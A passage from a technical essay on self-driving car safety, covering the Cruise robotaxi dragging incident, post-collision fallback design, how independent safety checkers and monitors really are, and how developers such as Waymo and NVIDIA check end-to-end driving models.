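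| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead; it is at 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | The robotaxi's collision checker predicts an impact |
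| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the system into a degraded mode, and it starts to slow down |
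| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

Exponent found that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The stopping-distance formula narrowly supports this. At 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second), with braking of 7 m/s² and a 0.2-second delay, a car needs about 6.5 metres to stop, and 6.6 were available.

The robotaxi sped up slightly, and 0.37 seconds later the collision checker predicted the impact. By then only about 3.5 metres remained, and braking could no longer prevent a collision. Even braking at 7 m/s² without any delay would have left an impact speed of about 11 mph.

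Part of the problem was that the software lost track of the woman 2 seconds before impact, and after that it classified and tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead and might be a person. Braking was a sensible precaution, but it reduced the robotaxi's impact speed by only 0.5 mph.

### The warning in the next lane

Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have reacted well before the woman entered its lane. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. An onboard camera then recorded the Nissan striking her.

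The robotaxi had plenty of room to stop at that point. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. With half a second to react and gentle braking of 4 m/s², it would have needed less than 12 metres. A simple rule such as "slow down when a vehicle hits a person nearby" could have prevented the second collision.

The car didn't need to predict where the Nissan would throw her, because slowing down is reasonable wherever she lands. The event was unusual, and some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of anticipating it, with one calling it an "insane hypothetical". But Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

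The robotaxi had also more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left it less time to react when she came back. California law requires drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken that law.

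### The pullover

When the bumper hit her, the collision detection system wrongly classified the frontal impact as a side impact. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, but the car's body hid much of the area near the bumper from its lidar. As a result, Cruise's software pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop, its fallback for a frontal impact.

Partly because of a mapping error, the software did not recognise that the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it tried to move over. The robotaxi set off about 0.05 seconds after stopping, too soon for anyone to examine the scene.

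The vehicle dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

A crude monitor stopped the robotaxi. It detected only that the wheels were slipping and the car was not moving as commanded, and had no information about a person. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). This is a good argument for simple checks that compare a command with its result, because they can catch problems that nobody listed in advance.

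The monitor's response was slow, however. The wheel started spinning 3.8 seconds after impact, the system entered its degraded mode 2 seconds later, and the car took another 3 seconds to stop. The investigators' report calls this an "immediate stop", but elsewhere describes the mode as slowing the car gradually. Full braking would have stopped the car in less than a metre, even at its highest speed during the pullover. Gentle braking was the wrong choice for a car that was dragging someone, though it suits one with a sensor fault on a motorway.

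Cruise's remote assistance centre, in Arizona, connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact. The operators could see and hear that it had hit a person, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited another three or four seconds before moving, a human would have been watching. That person would still have needed the power to keep the car stationary and time to understand the slightly delayed video.

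### Two accounts and a recall

In its summary of the investigation, Cruise wrote that the robotaxi had "unavoidably struck" the woman. It attributed the first collision to the Nissan's driver and the dragging to the misclassified impact, and listed the mapping error as a contributing factor. These findings are consistent with the recorded data, but "unavoidably" is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that earlier braking would have avoided contact.

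Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge the robotaxi against a human driver. A human probably could not have reacted in 0.78 seconds, so the collision was arguably unavoidable for a person who had ignored everything up to then. Koopman objects that companies promote robotaxis as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. By that standard, the robotaxi did badly. The pullover fell short even of the human standard, since Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

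Koopman had no separate access to the data, and the published version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places. His account therefore reinterprets the company's evidence and is not an independent investigation. But his main technical criticisms are based on times and speeds that Exponent itself reported, and the redacted parts of a company-commissioned report are unlikely to contain facts that make the company look better.

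Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October, but that nobody pointed it out to the officials. Cruise tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm found no evidence of intent to deceive. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

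On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary from the US road-safety regulator, the defect could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

That repair addressed the worst part of the robotaxi's behaviour. But as NHTSA describes it, the recall concerned only what the car did after a collision, so it left open why the robotaxi kept accelerating after the Nissan hit someone in the next lane. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

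The regulator's figures also suggest why the fault went unnoticed. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians but only five collisions with them, three of which caused injuries, so in ordinary driving it had gained almost no experience of what its cars did after hitting a person. Developers need to test a fallback for such rare events deliberately, in simulation and on closed courses, with dummies in awkward positions.

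### Checking the fallback

Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the robotaxi. A self-check that tested only for broken components would probably have passed it as fit to drive. The fallback therefore needs its own check of the scene before the car moves.

Such a check can use evidence from before the collision. The robotaxi had tracked a pedestrian nearby and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It then hit something and was no longer tracking her. A simple rule could treat anyone who disappears close to the car around the time of an impact as possibly underneath it. Koopman recommends that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under it.

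False alarms matter much less here, because the car is already stationary and the check runs only after an impact. If a car has any contact once in 1,000 hours, and the check keeps it still unnecessarily after half of those contacts, the car waits needlessly once in 2,000 hours, compared with a needless emergency stop every 28 hours in the earlier example. Designers can therefore make this check very sensitive.

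Sensors near the ground would provide more direct evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) already requires something similar for automated parking. Testers place an object near a parked vehicle, matching the size of the smallest road user the system can detect, and the vehicle must not set off. The test doesn't explicitly include a person under the car, but a manufacturer could easily add that case. The regulation also requires a parking vehicle to enter the minimal risk condition immediately after damage that it recognises. As in San Francisco, the outcome depends on whether the vehicle recognises what has happened.

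### When to stay still

Koopman advises waiting briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even under pressure to clear the road. Cruise had faced such pressure. In August 2023, a line of its stationary robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and the city had complained about robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have encouraged a design that pulled over quickly. If so, Cruise was reducing a common nuisance but risking a rare and much worse outcome, as designers do when they weaken an oversensitive check.

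Waiting a minute after hitting a person is clearly worth the inconvenience on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but it can be dangerous on a motorway. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second needs about 79 metres to stop even with a half-second reaction time, and many drivers take longer to react. A car on a railway crossing may have to move before anyone answers. The car should therefore stay still after an impact by default, with a short list of exceptions for places where staying is likely to kill someone.

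According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance for the UN regulation also allows for cases where a vehicle needs to move after a collision before anyone can verify the state of its driving system. This exception is sensible for a car in a train's path, but a manufacturer could also use it to justify moving a car that is merely blocking a lane. The exception would be safer if it required some evidence that nobody was under or against the vehicle.

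A remote operator also needs the right information and limited powers. The first clip Cruise's car sent lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A 14-second clip, sent three minutes after the impact, still left out the dragging. A live view around the wheels and the last known position of each person nearby would be much more useful. Under the EU regulation, an operator cannot drive the vehicle remotely. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, about half the speed Cruise's robotaxi reached without human approval.

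If the connection fails, the car should normally stay where it is until someone arrives. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. This is plausible for an attentive driver, but Uber's operator in Tempe was not watching the road.

Staying still doesn't end the harm either. When the robotaxi finally stopped, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg. Emergency crews reached her about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote centre to keep the car in place while they worked to free her. A bystander had called them, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had called.

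## How independent a safety check has to be

A safety check prevents harm only when it catches something that the main system missed. Suppose a car's main detector misses one hazard in 1,000, and a separate checker misses one in 100. Together they would miss only one hazard in 100,000 if the checker did equally well on all hazards, whether or not the detector missed them. The checker usually does worse on the hazards that the detector misses, so the combined miss rate is usually higher.

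Out of a million hazards, the detector misses 1,000 and the checker misses 10,000. If their misses were independent, the car would fail to react to about 10 hazards. If the checker instead misses 30% of the detector's 1,000, the car fails to react to 300. The checker's other 9,700 misses do no harm, because the detector catches those hazards. The checker therefore cuts failures by a factor of about 3, not 100, even though it catches 99% of hazards when engineers test it alone.

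Two components can fail together because of a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or blind spot, such as mud on a shared lidar, causes both to fail. Components with nothing in common can also fail together, because some hazards are harder to detect than others. Suppose 1% of hazards are hard to detect, such as a person in dark clothes on a wet night. Two separately built detectors each miss half of the hard hazards and one in 1,000 of the easy ones, and within each group their misses are independent. Each detector misses about 0.6% of all hazards. Multiplying these two rates would give a joint miss rate of 0.0036%, but the true rate is 0.25%, about 70 times higher.

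Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general rule that the joint failure rate of two components is the product of their individual rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the same cases are difficult for both. Engineers rarely know this covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

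Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams work separately from one specification, the machine runs all their programs, and a voter takes the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

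Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

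Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited precision the task required. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out one of these possibilities. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Even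 the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

### The dispute and a repeat with AI

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such a small task left little room for different solutions. They also cited their own experiments, which they believed had given different results.

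In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments might have used harder test cases. The 200 cases were only an entry test, since the students had already tested their own programs. UCLA's latest specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so it left less room for different solutions than Knight and Leveson's six-page one.

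The UCLA researchers had also counted identical faults and, as far as their papers showed, had never tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults doesn't test this, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A later NASA-led experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test independence. It used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, and Knight and Leveson report that it reached the same conclusion as their own experiment. John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, was in the NASA group.

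The reply is convincing on the main point, but the experiment covered only one small task. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for that task, not that extra versions were useless. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about 17-fold. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen more than 600-fold.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Out of a million test cases, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and each failed at least once,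 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. Under the specification, each program had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. These agents' programs instead tested the circle that passes through all three points, which can be enormous if the points are nearly in line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them.

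Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting improved much less on their average.

### Separately trained networks

Independence is attractive because it would make cars far easier to test. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, estimated how much test driving it would take to show that a car's perception is safe enough. In their most favourable case, perception errors are allowed to cause at most one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres. A company would have to drive about 15 billion kilometres without such an accident to show this with 95% confidence.

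If the car has two independent detectors, either of which can trigger a response on its own, each must fail no more than once in about 71,000 kilometres. About 260,000 kilometres of testing without a failure would be enough to show this for each detector. The total test distance falls from 15 billion kilometres to about 520,000, but only if the detectors' failures are unrelated.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether different networks make independent errors, using networks that classified small images such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks had different training data and designs, their errors had a correlation of about 0.60. If two such networks have equal error rates, each is wrong on at least about 60% of the images that the other gets wrong, so a system that fails only when both are wrong would still fail more than half as often as one network alone.

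The researchers also gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to stand in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation further, but not enough to allow the large reduction in testing. They could also train the networks to make unrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. The figure of 0.60 may not apply to a camera and a lidar on a real road, which differ much more than two views of a digit. Still, a claim that two detectors are independent needs evidence from those detectors.

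The most useful evidence of a checker's independence is its miss rate on hazards that the main system has missed. Engineers can collect such cases from test drives and run the checker on them, as long as misses are reasonably common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems need. Joint failures would be so rare that finding enough of them would take about as long as testing the whole system directly.

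### A check that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby get round the problem for very simple checkers by considering the probability that a checker has any flaw at all, instead of estimating how often it fails. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an engineer could reasonably argue that its design is free of them.

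Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails when it is needed, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which its design would make it fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The proof is short:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails. Both systems can therefore fail together only if B is imperfect.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The probability of joint failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
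3. B's design either has a flaw or does not, and this stays the same from one emergency to the next. A difficult emergency makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot put a flaw into B's design. It is therefore valid to multiply the two probabilities.

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. These are the same numbers as in the multiplication at the start of this section, but the 1% is now the probability that the checker would ever miss a hazard, not the share of hazards it misses. This far stronger claim needs evidence such as a formal proof, careful review and tests without a single failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for software with this kind of evidence.

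The bound averages over two possibilities. If every car of one model runs the same checker, there is a 99% probability that no checker will ever miss a hazard and a 1% probability that they all have the same flaw. If they do, the calculation assumes that the checker adds no protection to any car.

The result doesn't help with a learned monitor that has already missed something in a test, because its pB is 1 and the bound is therefore pA. Such a monitor may still prevent many accidents, but its developers have to measure how often its failures overlap with those of the system it checks. The theorem is better suited to small geometric checkers, such as those in Certified Control and Perception Simplex, within the conditions that their proofs cover. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand...* to a "quasi-perfect" checker,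 which might fail but only extremely rarely.

### What the bound leaves out

The simple product does not cover common causes, such as a requirement that the designers of both systems misunderstood. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a failure:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. If engineers then cut the probability that the checker is imperfect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall only to about 1 in 100,000. Improving the checker further would achieve little unless engineers also reduced the common causes.

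Sensors need a similar allowance, because a monitor often uses the same sensors as the system it checks. Littlewood and Rushby give Qantas Flight 72 as an example of how sensor processing can be a weak point in an otherwise diverse design. The software that filtered the false angle-of-attack values had no separately designed backup.

A monitor can also work correctly and still have no effect. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer that controlled the movement of fuel between tanks was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to ignore this monitor unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not treat them as failed. The crew landed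 safely in Amsterdam. The monitor measured the fuel independently, but its alarm depended on whether the computers it was supposed to back up were judged to have failed.

The bound also assumes that the monitor tests for the right thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have prevented the reset.

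On Flight 903, the monitor intervened when it should not have. The product pA × pB covers only cases where a monitor fails to intervene when it should. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of false alarms separately, from how often they occur and how much harm each one does. A monitor that can blank a pilot's displays needs much stronger evidence than one that turns on a warning light.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

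Carmakers have to judge independence when they apply ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Part 9, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), explains how engineers can split a strict requirement between two elements that each satisfy it, and develop each to a lower grade. For example, they can replace one grade D requirement with two at grade B. This is attractive for self-driving cars because large neural networks are very hard to develop to grade D.

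The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both have to meet the original grade, and the carmaker gains nothing from the split. Engineers therefore look for any single event that could make both elements fail. Showing that a fault in one cannot spread to the other is not enough, because a power cut, for instance, still stops two programs that cannot overwrite each other's memory.

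*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, reports that companies do not always apply the method as its drafters intended. The method is meant for systematic failures, such as design mistakes. It does not relax the requirements for random hardware faults, so a carmaker cannot use it to justify less reliable chips.

In practice, a main system and its check often share several things:

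| What they share | How it can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Mud on the only lidar hides a pedestrian from the detector and the checker. |
| Maps | A lane edge in the wrong place misleads the planner and any checker that uses the same map. |
| Power and computers | One failed power supply or chip stops both. |
| Training data | Two networks that learned from recordings with few wheelchair users may both miss one. |
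| Assumptions | If both rely on dry-road braking, both start to brake too late in the rain. |

Shared training data and assumptions are harder to find than a shared power supply, which an engineer can see on a wiring diagram. Two components can have separate hardware and software and still have the same blind spot. The standard also deals with malfunctions and, as ISO states, does not address "nominal performance". A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may not be malfunctioning. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore proposes ways to extend the search for common causes to such technological shortcomings.

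More separation can also cause problems. Uber had switched off Volvo's separate emergency braking system in Tempe, partly because of radar interference. Perception Simplex braked needlessly because its checker had no lane information.

### Borrowing the learned system's lanes

Synergistic Simplex is an attempt to prevent those needless stops. Bansal and colleagues let the checker use the lane boundaries the learned system found. An obstacle in the car's own lane still triggers braking. If the obstacle is in an adjacent lane, the car only releases the throttle, and it ignores obstacles farther away.

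Safety standards generally keep unverified outputs out of a safety check, because a fault in the learned system could then disable the check as well. Bansal and colleagues set out to prove when it is safe to make an exception. They draw the software as a network of functions, with an arrow wherever one function depends on another and could inherit its faults. They then sort the learned system's functions by their relation to the obstacle detector, which is the function that the checker monitors:

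- **Independent.** No path of arrows connects the function with the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection is their example. The checker may use its output, because a fault in the obstacle detector cannot reach the checker that way.
- **Upstream.** The obstacle detector depends on the function. The checker may not use its output. If a preprocessing step wrongly deleted the lidar points on a pedestrian, for example, both the detector and the checker could miss that person.
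- **Downstream.** The function depends on the obstacle detector. Feeding its output back to the checker would create a loop that the model cannot represent, so they exclude this case and leave it for future work.

The proof for independent functions covers the case in which the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. The checker then protects the car exactly as Perception Simplex does. If both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error leads to unsafe driving by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so in an unguarded car, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker. The probability of unsafe driving is then:

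| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |
| No checker | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal. That could be true if double failures are rare or lane errors seldom mislead the checker, but with these made-up values, the danger in a double failure nearly triples.

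Double failures may not be very rare, because in this proof two outputs count as independent if neither depends on the other, even if faults often affect both at once. In the test system, one end-to-end model produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a fault in an early processing step could spoil both. Lane detection still counts as independent under this definition. The rule stops the checker from using a faulty upstream step directly, but the same fault could reach it through the lanes.

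### Testing the assumptions

The main experiment was the simulation described earlier, in which the learned driving model TransFuser++ missed an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded model hit it in every run. Both guarded versions always avoided it, but neither finished the route because each run ended in an emergency stop. When the obstacle was beside the lane, Synergistic Simplex completed seven of ten runs, compared with one for Perception Simplex. In the other three, the car braked because the lane data placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane.

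Ten runs per setting is a small sample. The improvement from 10% to 70% is unlikely to be chance, but seven successes in ten are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as 26%. The runs also took place in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic, so they provide little evidence about rarer conditions.

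The researchers created the fault by recording the model's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The comparison is fair because every version faces the same mistake. But the replay doesn't reproduce how a real detector may notice an obstacle late, lose track of it or cause a sudden swerve. It also leaves lane detection undisturbed, so the experiment never tests the double failure that makes the new design riskier.

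Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption that lane data is correct by comparing it with the assumption that the brakes work. A car with wrong lane data could drift into oncoming traffic whatever its checker does. This argument is reasonable for a large, lasting error but weaker for a brief one. In the Certified Control tests, openpilot made several lane errors on recorded drives and corrected them all within a few seconds. A car might drive through such an error without harm. But if the error made a stationary car in its own lane appear to be in the next one, a checker that relied on the lane data would release the throttle when it should brake.

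Both designs assume that obstacles do not move, an assumption that matters even more on a city street. The pedestrian in Tempe was outside the SUV's lane until about 1.5 seconds before impact. While she was in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex would have released the throttle instead of braking. Perception Simplex treats everything in view as being in the car's lane, so it would probably have braked earlier, but it would also have braked for a parked motorcycle in the same place. A safer version of the new design would account for an object's motion as well as its lane.

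Bansal and colleagues also tested the reverse link, which gives the main system a second attempt before the checker overrides it. TransFuser++ cannot take instructions from a checker, so they used a different planner in another simulator. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs, because the planner could sometimes change lanes before the checker had to brake. This link is easier to justify than the borrowed lanes, since the checker still tests the new plan and can stop the car. They have not yet tested both links in one system.

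## Checking machines driven by a single learned model

Most safety checks examine what one module passes to the next, such as a list of objects, a forecast or a path. An end-to-end model may never produce an object list or a forecast, which leaves a checker with less to examine. Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve now train their driving models end to end.

### Why developers removed the boundaries

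In an older driving system, a programmer decides what the software records about each object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a vehicle record with fields for type, speed and whether a turn signal is on. Anything without a field is lost, like the phone in the pedestrian's hand in the Autoware example. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

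Waymo's model therefore learns its own way of describing each object as a list of numbers, called a vector. According to the newsletter, this probably works like a technique Waymo published in 2024, in which a pedestrian's vector might encode the position of the head, arms and legs.

The model learns what to put in the vector from the quality of the final path. Suppose an early stage with adjustable settings θ (theta) turns sensor data into a vector z, and a later stage turns z into a path. Training compares the path with what a good driver did and calculates an error L. The effect of the early settings on that error is

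∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂path × ∂path/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

The middle factor measures how much the path depends on each number in z. A detector trained separately may receive the same penalty for missing a car parked behind a fence as for missing a cyclist ahead. In joint training, the car behind the fence hardly affects the path, so the model learns mainly to detect the cyclist. Later stages can also learn to tolerate the typical mistakes of earlier ones, whereas a separately built planner would inherit them.

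The same factor has a drawback for safety. Training does little to make the early stage preserve information that almost never affected the path in the training data, such as the presence of a person lying in the road.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that the company used to prefer separate modules because they were much easier to debug. It gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult". In an October 2025 post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy adds that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. If a pedestrian glances at the road, a programmer has to decide whether to pass on the glance, a probability of crossing or a predicted path, and each choice loses information.

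Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that engineers can train several modules together rather than build a single undivided network. A developer can therefore train the modules jointly and still keep outputs that a checker can read.

### What a checker loses

In the extreme case, a single learned model outputs only a path. A perception check then has no object list to compare with the lidar, and an interpretation check has no forecast to compare with what happens next. Investigators also have less evidence. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could read how Uber's software had classified the woman the car struck, and what path it had predicted for her, at each moment. A model without those outputs would have left only the sensor recordings and the car's planned path.

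Sural and Rajkumar (2026) explain in *DriveSafer* that early end-to-end models produced steering and pedal commands directly, but these did not carry over well to vehicles that handle differently. Most recent models instead produce a short path and leave the commands to a controller built for the vehicle. Developers kept the path and commands separate for convenience, but this also lets a plan checker test the path.

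The checker still needs information about what is on the road. One option is to train the model to output a list of objects alongside the path. If the list includes a pedestrian and the path runs through them, the checker can reject the path. But if an early layer loses the information about the pedestrian, the list and the path will probably both be wrong, and the checker will approve the path. A list from the same model therefore helps the checker catch planning mistakes, but rarely helps when the model has missed an object.

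The alternative is a checker with its own perception. An end-to-end driver makes little difference to such a checker, because a geometric lidar algorithm finds obstacles the same way whatever drives the car. Synergistic Simplex already guards an end-to-end model. Perception Simplex compared the obstacles it detected with Apollo's list before it intervened. Without such a list, the checker has to test the car's path against the obstacles directly. This is harder because the checker must judge whether the car is slowing enough, but it also covers the case where the main system has detected an obstacle and is about to hit it anyway.

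### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a model with three large parts. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around if a vehicle is on fire ahead, even though the lanes are clear. A decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

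Waymo trains perception, interpretation and action together, and the three parts exchange learned vectors. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements in a form that other software can read. Waymo says it does this partly to validate the car's decisions while it is driving. These outputs also help before deployment, because engineers who know which objects are in a recorded scene can test whether the encoder finds them all.

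A separate onboard layer then verifies the path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and "non-negotiable" for driverless operation. The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks one or risks a collision. Waymo describes it as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

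It is unclear how independent the layer is. According to the 2025 post, the decoder that generates the path also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, or on the model's list of objects, an error in the encoder could corrupt both the planned path and the check. If it processes the sensor data separately, it could catch a pedestrian the encoder missed. Waymo's public account is consistent with either design, or a mixture.

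Littlewood and Rushby's bound is of little use for a learned checker, whose value depends on how many of the driving model's dangerous paths it stops. Neither of Waymo's posts gives that figure or a rate of false vetoes. The company's crash record covers the driver and the layer together, so it doesn't show how much the layer contributes.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA supplies carmakers with computers and driving software. Its end-to-end model, Alpamayo, takes in video and writes out its reasoning as it decides how to drive. The first released version has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

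NVIDIA's Halos is a collection of safety measures ranging from chips to simulation and inspection. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* includes among them "algorithmic safety", which pairs Alpamayo with independent safety checks. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software runs Alpamayo in one stack, alongside a second stack with safety-certified perception and planning. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components.

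This looks like Simplex on a large scale, with Alpamayo as the complex controller and the older stack as the one engineers trust. A second stack with its own object list gives a checker much of the information it lacks when a single model drives. But a full perception and planning system is far more complicated than a controller that only brakes, so it is harder to prove correct.

A certificate for a development process doesn't show how often a detector misses a pedestrian in the rain. In its safety report, NVIDIA treats such misses separately from malfunctions.

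The hardest part of such a design is deciding what to do when the stacks disagree. Suppose Alpamayo plans to pass a stopped bus and the other stack plans to wait behind it. Always choosing the more cautious plan would leave the car stuck behind stopped buses, but always choosing Alpamayo's would make the other stack useless as a check. NVIDIA does not explain on its product pages how the evaluator chooses, or how much the two stacks share. The first car to use the software, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, requires a driver to supervise it, so its performance on the road will be weak evidence of how well the checks work without one.

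### Mobileye and Tesla

Mobileye uses learned models widely but wants to keep some of them away from safety decisions. Its *Compound AI* (2025) argues for using several specialised components rather than one model that learns everything. RSS, the company's set of rules for safe distances, covers principles that Mobileye thinks "don't need to be learned".

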